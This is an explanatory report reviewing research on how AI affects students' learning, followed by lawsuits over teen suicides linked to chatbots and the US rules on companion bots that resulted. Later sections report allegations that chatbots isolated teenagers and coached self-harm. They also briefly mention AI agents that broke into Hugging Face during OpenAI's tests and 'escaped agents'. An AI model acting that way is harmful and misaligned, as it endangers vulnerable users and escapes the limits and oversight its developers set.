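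In another much-quoted experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine, or neither, while wearing caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt less ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in this group couldn't quote a sentence from what they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt".

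The inability to quote is less surprising than it sounds, since people can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't write. Weaker connectivity during the task is also to be expected from someone doing less of the work, and it doesn't show lasting damage. The better test was an optional fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written alone got access to it. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity. But only 18 people took part, in two groups, and those who came back may have differed from those who didn't. AVID Open Access' *The Cognitive Cost of AI and Convenience, an MIT Study* notes that the researchers called their conclusions preliminary. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay that ChatGPT writes, but it can't support headlines about ChatGPT harming the brain.

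GIPA contrasts this with a trial on about a hundred law students in Minnesota, some of whom used AI to summarise and combine legal materials. On a later closed-book test, they scored almost the same as the others (3.88 and 3.86). Their memos, written without AI, were also better, but apparently because AI had helped them make better notes to work from, not because their unaided skill had improved. The researchers had predicted that the AI users' skills would decline and found no sign of it. In this trial the AI produced an intermediate document that the students then had to work from, whereas in the MIT experiment it could produce the finished essay.

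### Homework over months and years

None of these experiments can show what happens to a teenager who outsources homework for two years. The main evidence on that comes from a working paper on China by Strömberg, Lei and Wu. It uses data on about 27,000 students aged roughly 12 to 18, with results from before generative AI as a baseline. The students decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the study isn't a randomised trial. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, reports that about 80% of them began using AI between 2023 and 2025. After five months, about half of those users were having AI do all their homework.

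Riley writes that by June 2025, overall performance on the high school entrance exam had fallen by 24%. *The 50 Percent Problem* (Riley, 2026), published a month before that claim, gives the same figure for monthly closed-book tests, so it isn't clear which exam the figure belongs to. A drop that large is also hard to believe if "overall" means every student. Students who outsourced everything made up at most half of the total, so if they account for the whole decline, their scores must have fallen by about half or more. The figure may describe only AI users.

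Selection is the larger problem. A student who is losing interest in school may start using AI to do her homework, but her marks would have fallen anyway. Comparing her marks before and after she started using AI doesn't solve this if her motivation changed at the same time. The Chinese data are still valuable because they cover real homework and exams that decide students' futures. Their results are in the same direction as those of the Turkish trial, where students didn't choose whether they got the chatbot.

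Rismanchian and colleagues made a cleverer comparison, using an American maths platform. Their study appears in a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford. Students can easily paste a written problem into a chatbot, but a problem built around a graph is harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising written problems than graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests. A general loss of motivation should have affected both kinds of problem, so it can't easily explain the difference. Something else may have changed for written problems in the same period, but the most natural explanation is that students were having chatbots do them.

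### Trials that found gains

AI helps some students do better on a later test. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study economics from a textbook, then paid them for good results on an exam. Students who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook. This gain is slightly larger than the loss from GPT Base in Turkey.

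Fischer and colleagues also made some students read by themselves before they could use the tutor. Students with unrestricted access did better than this group by 0.21 SD, although the restriction should have helped if early access tempts people to skip the hard part. The task may explain some of the difference from the results in Turkey. These students were trying to understand a text for an exam and had no exercises to hand in, so the AI could do little of their work for them.

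A Harvard physics trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), made a more demanding comparison. It tested a purpose-built AI tutor, based on research about how people learn, against classes in which students work on problems instead of just listening to a lecture. The tutor outperformed the classes. This shows that AI can teach well under good conditions, but we can infer little from it about a student who uses ChatGPT the night before a deadline.

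AI can also help children without talking to them. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested an assistant that suggests replies for human tutors to use during online maths lessons. Tutors can edit or ignore the suggestions. The trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6 (mostly aged eight to 12). Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutors had access to the tool, compared with 62% when they did not. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often gave generic praise.

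This improvement is cheap, at about $20 per tutor a year, but its long-term benefit is unproven. Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool mainly by end-of-year maths scores, which did not improve significantly. A real effect would have been hard to detect because the trial lasted only about two months and pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers projected a gain of only 0.024 SD over a full year.

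Longer trials in American schools have found small gains, with little sign that the AI caused them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in daily remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches students rather than giving them answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. But these gains resemble those from practising on Khan Academy without AI, and the main obstacle was getting students to use the tutor at all.

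In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of AI from that of the practice software in a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Some students had AI support and others had only the standard software. The researchers also varied whether students had to master one skill before moving on to the next. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came from combining AI with this mastery rule, but the researchers call even those gains only marginally significant.

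The gains and losses in these trials come from different uses of AI, so they don't cancel out. A well-designed physics tutor doesn't help a student who copies answers from a general chatbot. The trials that found gains still count against any claim that AI is bad for learning in general, and against banning it from every lesson.

### Which designs help

Trials like these are a small part of the research on AI in education. In their March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues found that only 20 of 818 papers gave strong evidence of cause and effect. By the November update, Walker and colleagues had found 52 such papers, 42 of them on AI tools for students. Most of the papers they screen are preprints, and the new studies are mainly about university students. A school that cites research on AI should be able to say whether that research is among the 52.

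The most consistent distinction in the update is between using AI to produce work and using it to learn. Students who have AI write their essays or code often do worse, or lose their advantage, when they later work alone. Results are better, though still mixed, when students use AI to understand new material. In one set of studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. This distinction is close to the one between education outsourcing and other uses of AI for schoolwork, so the critics are right to focus on outsourcing. However, the evidence comes partly from comparing students who chose different uses, so some of the difference may be due to the students themselves.

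Tools that withhold answers seemed more promising in March than they do now. The first review favoured chatbots with such safeguards over general-purpose ones. According to the update, educational tools don't always do better than ordinary chatbots, and researchers still don't know which features matter most. The Turkish result fits this more cautious view, because refusing to give answers prevented a loss there but produced no gain. Developers might sensibly use safeguards to prevent harm to learning and look for other ways to improve it.

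The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a Python course in which every student had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the system adjusted the difficulty to each student's performance, and these students did better on the final exam. Both groups had equal access to explanations, so the benefit came from keeping the problems hard enough to require effort but not so hard that students gave up.

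Giving the AI to teachers doesn't always help students either. Some of the researchers behind the GPT Base trial ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey. Students became less engaged when their teachers had an AI tool, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks teachers were using it to generate homework and lesson plans with very little of their own input. Tutor CoPilot, which helped the weakest tutors most, offered a suggestion about one child's mistake when the tutor had to respond, and the tutor still had to read it and decide what to say. That may be why it worked better, but the two tools differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

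Children may ignore an AI learning tool, whatever its design. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave elementary pupils dedicated time for an AI reading platform, and nearly half of those left to work alone never used it. Adding an in-person tutor to keep pupils engaged increased use, but Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that across such evaluations human oversight has improved engagement and not achievement. Students often avoid chatbots that make them do the work themselves, though they readily use ones that finish their homework for them.

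### Young children and lasting effects

Much of the public worry is about young children, but the trials provide the least evidence about them. All 14 of the student studies in the March review took place in high schools or universities. Tutor CoPilot involved younger pupils, but they were talking to a human tutor, and many of the children in the reading trials barely used the AI. None of these studies shows how a seven-year-old is affected by learning to write with a chatbot always available.

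Results from older students may not apply to young children, for whom the effects could be better or worse. Fesler and colleagues describe a finding from before generative AI that beginners gain from worked examples, while more advanced learners do better solving problems on their own. Young children might therefore benefit from an AI that shows them each step. But they also have less knowledge to help them notice its mistakes. An undergraduate who stops writing essays loses practice in a skill she already has, whereas a child might never acquire it. Nobody has tested whether this makes the loss larger or harder to reverse for children.

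The evidence on lasting effects is nearly as thin. Some of the gains in the Stanford update remained three days to a week later, which is a short time in an education. The harm in the Turkish trial appeared on exams taken minutes after practice, so it isn't known whether those students caught up before their finals. A small loss could disappear with revision, or it could build up if later topics depend on one the student never properly learned.

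Most of these trials also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. In the programming trial, people had to think about the task at least long enough to type a question. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with AI agents, which can finish a job with hardly any input.

A long trial would be difficult, since even paid volunteers wouldn't stay off AI for an hour. But researchers wouldn't need to keep children off AI entirely. They could randomly assign schools to do more written work under supervision, or to use tutors that ask students to try first, and then compare unaided reading, writing and maths several years later. Even a small difference in exposure to AI would be informative if enough schools took part.

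## What students do with AI outside experiments

Until someone runs a years-long trial, the best evidence on students' everyday use of AI comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used its records to compare word problems with graph problems. The evidence for a change in study time is strong, but the evidence for lost knowledge rests on far less data. Surveys and institutional inquiries also provide evidence, but they mostly record what people say about AI, which is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned.

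### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian, a doctoral student, worked with four employees of McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. They had 3.2 million records from between 2015 and 2025 of students working on maths topics from Grade 5 (age 10 or 11) to College Algebra. The records show how long a student took but not what else was on her screen, so the researchers needed an indirect way to detect AI use.

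Students can paste word problems into a chatbot. In graph problems, they have to read a plot and move parts of it around in an interactive window. They could send a chatbot a screenshot, but they would still have to draw the graph themselves. If students began using chatbots to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

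Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters:

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

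Time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, while time on graph problems stayed about the same. The percentages describe the end of the period and assume that the effect grew steadily. Assuming a single lasting drop instead gives drops of 10% for college students and 14% for high school students, which are closer to an average over the whole period. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall reversed that trend.

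The researchers suspect that some students answer in seconds and pull the average down, so a fall of 27% doesn't mean that every student works a quarter faster. Their method averages the logarithm of time, which gives very short attempts a lot of weight. If an ordinary attempt takes four minutes and a copied one takes ten seconds, copying about a tenth of attempts would produce the whole fall among college students. Those copied attempts could come from a few students who copy nearly everything or many who copy occasionally.

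Either way, it is much less outsourcing than Riley reports from China, where roughly 40% of students had AI do all their homework. If ALEKS students had copied 40% of their word problems, the average would have fallen by more than half.

### With and without supervision

ALEKS also provides a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it at a supervised testing centre, and others take it at home. Rismanchian and colleagues compared 12.2 million response times from the two settings. At home, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. Under supervision, it didn't change, with a margin of error of about 3% in either direction.

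This is the best reason to think AI is the cause, even though the researchers never saw anyone use it. Students who had simply become quicker at word problems would be quicker at the testing centre too. The differences by age also fit this explanation, because older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots.

The researchers then looked at what students knew. New students usually take the placement test once at home, practise on ALEKS, and take it again. The software chooses most questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time. The researchers therefore used only the extra questions it assigned at random. On supervised retakes, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a student who would once have got 80% right would now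 get about 75%. FutureEd describes a fall from 80% to about 60%, but that would mean the odds fell by more than 60%. On unsupervised retakes, the odds rose by 85%.

The estimate for supervised retakes comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. When the researchers shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels at random, 5.6% of the shuffles gave an effect at least as large, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among problems of similar difficulty. So there was probably a loss, but it could have been trivial or serious. The study times and test answers also come from different groups of students, so the researchers couldn't check whether a student who copied homework later failed a test.

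### The pandemic, phones and reading

Neither school closures nor phones explain the change in study time well. A student who missed months of algebra should struggle with graphs as well as word problems, and a student distracted by her phone has no obvious reason to hurry through only one kind of problem. Phones were also common for years before 2022, and during those years word problems were taking slightly longer.

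The pandemic is harder to rule out as a cause of the lower test scores. Rismanchian and colleagues repeated the analysis without the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021, and the result barely changed. But the answers they used begin in the third quarter of 2020, so the analysis has no pre-pandemic baseline. Many students who took the test in 2024 or 2025 had also been in middle school or early high school during the closures, and excluding the early results doesn't remove the effects on them.

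Weaker reading is probably the best alternative explanation. It would lower scores on word problems more than on graphs, whether the cause was the pandemic, phones or something else. Scores could fall under supervision and rise at home if students read less well than before and also used AI on the unsupervised test, although the researchers argue that only AI could cause both changes. Comparing word problems with long and short texts could help test this, since weaker reading should lower scores more on the long ones.

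AI probably still accounts for some of the loss, since the randomised trial in Turkey found one too.

### What students report

Records from one maths platform can't show how many students use AI for history essays, so researchers have to ask. Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. That figure says little about education outsourcing, because it includes a student who once asked a chatbot to explain a term. The separate uses are more informative:

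| Use of AI in preparing assessed work | Students who had ever done it |
|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% |
| Summarising an article | 49% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% |

The clearest case of outsourcing is including AI text without editing it, which 3% of students had done in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The share who edited the text first did not change, but editing can mean anything from changing a few words to a thorough rewrite. Summaries are also hard to classify, because they can help a student decide what to read or replace assigned reading. The question was whether students had "ever" done these things, so the answers don't show how often they did them.

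American teenagers seem to use AI to find answers more often than to draft papers. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 by Britebound, an education non-profit. In the survey, 61% used AI to find answers to homework problems, 51% to explain difficult concepts and 24% to draft papers. Black students were more likely than their peers to use AI only for answers, as were public school students whose parents had no four-year degree. If this kind of use harms learning, it could widen existing gaps.

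Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a smaller survey, covers 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 70% used AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 25% handed in AI answers unchanged, 31% reworded them and 35% improved them using their own knowledge. Common Sense Media counts all three groups as handing off critical thinking, which is too broad because improving an answer takes some thinking. Handing in answers unchanged is a better measure of outsourcing, and about 18% of all the teenagers surveyed did so.

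*More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Two-thirds thought that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, but Schwartz told Education Week (2026) that this belief "isn't proof". Students in the Turkish trial misjudged how much they had learned, so the worries of students in the RAND study may also be inaccurate.

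Surveys probably understate outsourcing, because students have reasons to hide it. Rismanchian and colleagues cite earlier research on 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since the researchers inferred AI use from students' behaviour and writing. Underreporting also affects surveys of high school students, which have found little change in admitted cheating since before ChatGPT. Admitted cheating might also have stayed level because AI replaced older ways of cheating, or because students don't think of using AI as cheating.

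### What the companies can see

AI companies have records of what students type. Anthropic narrowed about a million conversations down to roughly 575,000 academic ones, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. FutureEd summarises the result as evidence that many college students appear to use AI to get answers and avoid mental work.

*How University Students Are (Really) Using Generative AI*, a newsletter, explains that the conversations came from accounts with university email addresses. This leaves out students who used a personal account or another company's chatbot, and nearly all schoolchildren. The records also end when the student closes the chat. If Claude writes an essay, Anthropic can't tell whether the student submits it, studies it as an example or throws it away, or whether her teacher allowed it.

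Trends in these data are hard to interpret too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's website between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Some students were on winter break, and new users mostly wanted help with other things, so the share could have fallen even if no student changed her habits.

OpenAI has published more about people practising with ChatGPT than about people copying from it. Its *Learning never stops* (2026) describes up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test their own knowledge. That is a lot of potentially useful practice, but it is a small share of ChatGPT use. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Even if each self-testing conversation contained ten messages, they would make up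 only about 4% of that traffic.

In the full report of the same name, OpenAI acknowledges that its homework analysis does not yet separate productive practice from quick answers. Critics care about this distinction, and few organizations besides OpenAI have the data to make it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) states that the company's general usage figures cover consumer plans and exclude its education products, so students whose universities pay for ChatGPT may be missing from them.

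### The Brookings and MIT inquiries

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded in January 2026 that the risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits". Its report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* by Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, reviewed over 400 studies. It also lists 226 interviews, 71 people in focus groups, 232 in consultations and 21 on Delphi panels, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to try to reach agreement. These add up to more than the stated total of 505, presumably because some people took part in more than one way.

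The Brookings researchers called their project a "premortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and ask why. This helps people find risks early but is a poor way to weigh those risks against benefits. Two of the three research questions were about risks, and the researchers had no common scale for comparing, say, a decline in a student's reading with an hour saved for a teacher. In NEPC's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), the education professor William Penuel objects that the researchers did not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. This matters because few studies of AI in schools are strong.

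The verdict therefore depends mainly on Brookings's argument that the risks damage the basic development children need to benefit from AI at all. This is plausible for a child who relies on a chatbot before she can read well. But Burns and colleagues associate the benefits with "narrow" uses of AI and the risks with "wide" ones, so the balance depends on how much children use AI in each way, which interviews can't establish. They say they aim to start a conversation, not give the definitive word.

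In a narrower inquiry, an MIT committee of faculty, students and staff met weekly in the spring of 2026, held listening sessions and ran a survey, which only 12% of those invited answered. It also used a campus survey with about 8,200 respondents and a student newspaper's poll, in which more than half of undergraduates said they used AI to complete coursework. The committee's August report (MIT, 2026) lists signs that AI is isolating students and undermining their mastery of their subjects.

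None of these sources tested what students know. The committee describes falling attendance at office hours without giving figures, and it heard only "anecdotally" that study groups were declining. It also warns of "cognitive surrender" and cites Shaw and Nave's paper, which may be why Marcetic credited the idea to MIT.

Testimony can still reveal losses that logs of students' AI use would miss. Some MIT instructors said they were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduate research assistants. A student who missed out on that job would lose a chance to learn, even if she never used AI herself.

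The committee also heard about pressures that AI didn't create. MIT students take on heavy workloads and said they were most tempted to use AI when they feared missing a deadline. Instructors have complained for at least two decades about distracting devices and students who care more about grades than learning. AI may make these problems worse, because a student in a hurry can now have it do an entire assignment. If so, lighter workloads might reduce outsourcing without any change to the chatbots.

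MIT could collect better evidence than it has so far through Parley, its system that gives everyone on campus access to several AI models. MIT staff could in theory see every request. With students' consent, researchers could compare those requests with results from supervised exams and directly observe what Rismanchian and colleagues had to infer. But MIT first has to decide what it will record, and students who want to hide their AI use could switch to another chatbot.

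## Case reports of harm to children

Evidence about the most serious harms comes mainly from individual cases, because a trial with a thousand students can detect a modest fall in test scores but would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one child in a hundred thousand. The best-documented cases are lawsuits. Two of these, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, were brought by parents whose teenage sons died by suicide after long use of chatbots. Both describe a plausible way for a chatbot to contribute to a child's death, but by December 2026 neither had led to a verdict on whether a chatbot had done so.

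### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its users created most of the characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the company, Google, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February.

Garcia alleged that her son had withdrawn from his family after forming a deep relationship with Character.AI's bots. She said that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents cited by KEYT, a California broadcaster, he was messaging a bot in the moments before he died.

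Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway did not accept this argument and let most of the claims proceed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation whose founder represented Garcia, stresses that Conway also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. But at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

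A jury will not decide that question, because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Fortune reports that the terms are secret and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about the facts.

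Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably only part of its trouble. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had also struggled to make money and had lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024.

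### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people he loved when he talked about his mental health and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Unlike Character.AI's bots, ChatGPT is a general assistant that millions of students use for homework.

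OpenAI replied in November that the death was a tragedy but "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a conversation that draws someone away from his family. If ChatGPT did recommend help over 100 times, its software had repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it more important to know what happened next. The earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the claim that ChatGPT started the crisis, but they don't rule out an effect, because a teenager already at risk may be the most affected by what a chatbot tells him.

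In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which describes eight of the cases. Five of those eight involve deaths, and only two of the people who died were minors. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health, for instance by reinforcing delusions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) therefore overstates the number of deaths when it calls all 12 wrongful death suits.

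By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability. They would still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

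Two of the newer cases started with school. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, among other things. His father said the family never worried about it. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" on a school-issued laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. These are also only allegations, but they suggest that rules written just for companion apps would miss some children who confide in a homework assistant.

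### From single cases to numbers

Doctors use case reports to spot harms that nobody has thought to study. A report can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it happens, so researchers know what to look for. Chatbot cases are unusually good for this because the software keeps a record of the conversation. A court can read what a chatbot wrote to a teenager in the months before he died, and coroners rarely have such a full record of what a friend said.

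The public mostly sees the excerpts that lawyers choose. OpenAI says that a full reading of Adam Raine's chats supports its side. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of independent evidence, because the same few organisations represent many of the families, and a complaint that succeeds in one court is likely to influence how lawyers write later ones.

It is harder still to work out what would have happened without the chatbot. Because many teenagers now use chatbots, many of those who die by suicide will have used one even if it had no effect on them. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Its broad definition of a companion included ChatGPT if a teenager used it for personal conversation. Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in a survey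 published in February 2026, and 12% of teenagers said they had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

Suppose that 1,000 teenagers died by suicide in a year, that chatbots had no influence on any of them, and that they had used chatbots as much as other teenagers. About 720 would have tried an AI companion, and about 120 would have asked a chatbot for emotional support. Investigators could find many distressing transcripts among those 120, even though chatbots contributed to none of the deaths. To show an effect, researchers would need to find that teenagers who used chatbots for emotional support died by suicide more often than otherwise similar teenagers who did not. That comparison would be difficult because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

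Lawsuits could also miss many cases. Parents may never see the conversations, and Habib's family waited three months for information from the police who were examining his devices. Lawsuits don't record the benefits either. If a chatbot persuades a teenager to call a helpline or wake her parents, nobody sues, and the family may never find out.

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that suggest they may be considering suicide, according to OpenAI figures summarized in Feedbagel's *Character.AI and Google Settle Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide and Self-Harm*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. The figure covers all ages, and the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower. It includes people who were already distressed when they turned to the chatbot, as well as any whom the chatbot made worse. Still, if one reply in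 a thousand made a crisis worse, more than a thousand people a week would be affected.

Companies could find out more without putting anyone at greater risk. With independent oversight, they could randomly assign different supportive replies to people who mention self-harm and compare how many in each group contact a crisis service. Character.AI's ban also created an opportunity for research, because it cut off many teenagers on a known date. With consent, researchers could have followed heavy users before and after the ban to see whether their mood improved or worsened. Some would have moved to another chatbot, which would also be useful to know.

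### Rules for companion chatbots

Regulators have acted without waiting for such studies. This is reasonable when a possible harm is severe and a precaution has few drawbacks, but it becomes harder to justify as the drawbacks grow.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots as companions and limit harm to minors. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that the agency can use such orders for broad studies without pursuing a specific enforcement action. The inquiry could therefore produce much better data than the lawsuits have, but it doesn't itself require companies to change anything.

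California passed a law the following month. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that operate companion chatbots. Among other things, they have to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
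- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue the company themselves, without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). From July 2027, companies will also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will not show what happened to the users afterwards.

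The duties towards minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get few of the protections. Italy's data protection authority has treated age checks as a separate legal duty. It fined the maker of Replika, another companion app, €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification. Strict checks would protect more children but would also require many adults to prove their age before a private conversation.

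New York and Connecticut have passed laws on companion chatbots too, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine. Disclosure alone would probably not have changed much in the cases behind the two lawsuits, because a teenager can know that a character is software and still become attached to it.

Younger children may be encountering chatbots in toys. In a March letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), lawmakers urged the FTC to act against companies that use unfair or deceptive practices to sell AI toys. They wrote that sellers often claim educational benefits for young children "despite the lack of evidence". Evidence is indeed lacking, since the classroom trials have hardly included young children.

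Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of calling harmful products safe, and focus particularly on what it told parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and large identical passages, so they amount to roughly one investigation filed in eight courts.

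These complaints also combine harms that the wider dispute tends to separate. The states cite suicides and damage to critical thinking alongside the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. Consumer protection law gives them a reason to combine these, because they can present each one as evidence that OpenAI's assurances of safety were false. Nine states are in effect trying to use liability to address the concerns of both sides. It is not yet known whether the courts will accept the argument.

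The order of events at the FTC also counts against a simple version of the distraction claim. The agency was already examining companion chatbots a year before it confirmed a broader investigation of AI companies, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported in September 2026. In October, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. Alarm about escaped agents can't have prevented the chatbot inquiry, although the two investigations may now compete for the same staff.

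### Who pressed for the rules

Bereaved parents did much of the campaigning. Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and founded an organisation that warns families about chatbots. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought many of the lawsuits. In *FTC’s AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, Public Citizen urged the FTC to go beyond a study.

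Child-safety advocates disagreed about what to ask for. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments and backed a stricter Californian bill, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology trade groups opposed the stricter bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that the vetoed bill could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

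Groups that also campaign on catastrophic risk played a supporting role. The Center for Humane Technology, which began as a critic of social media and now also warns about advanced AI, backed Garcia's lawsuit. Encode, a youth-led group, had co-sponsored California's vetoed 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. In January 2025 it joined Tech Justice Law in asking the FTC to investigate Replika, eight months before the agency opened its own inquiry.

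Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety, two organisations at the centre of the extinction debate, is a party to either lawsuit. They may still have worked on the issue, since most campaigning happens outside court, and there is no sign that they opposed protections for children. But the people who set the agenda on companion chatbots were mostly parents, consumer advocates and lawyers with experience of suing social media companies. The neglect claim is therefore fairly accurate about who led this work, but wrong if it means that nobody concerned about catastrophe helped.

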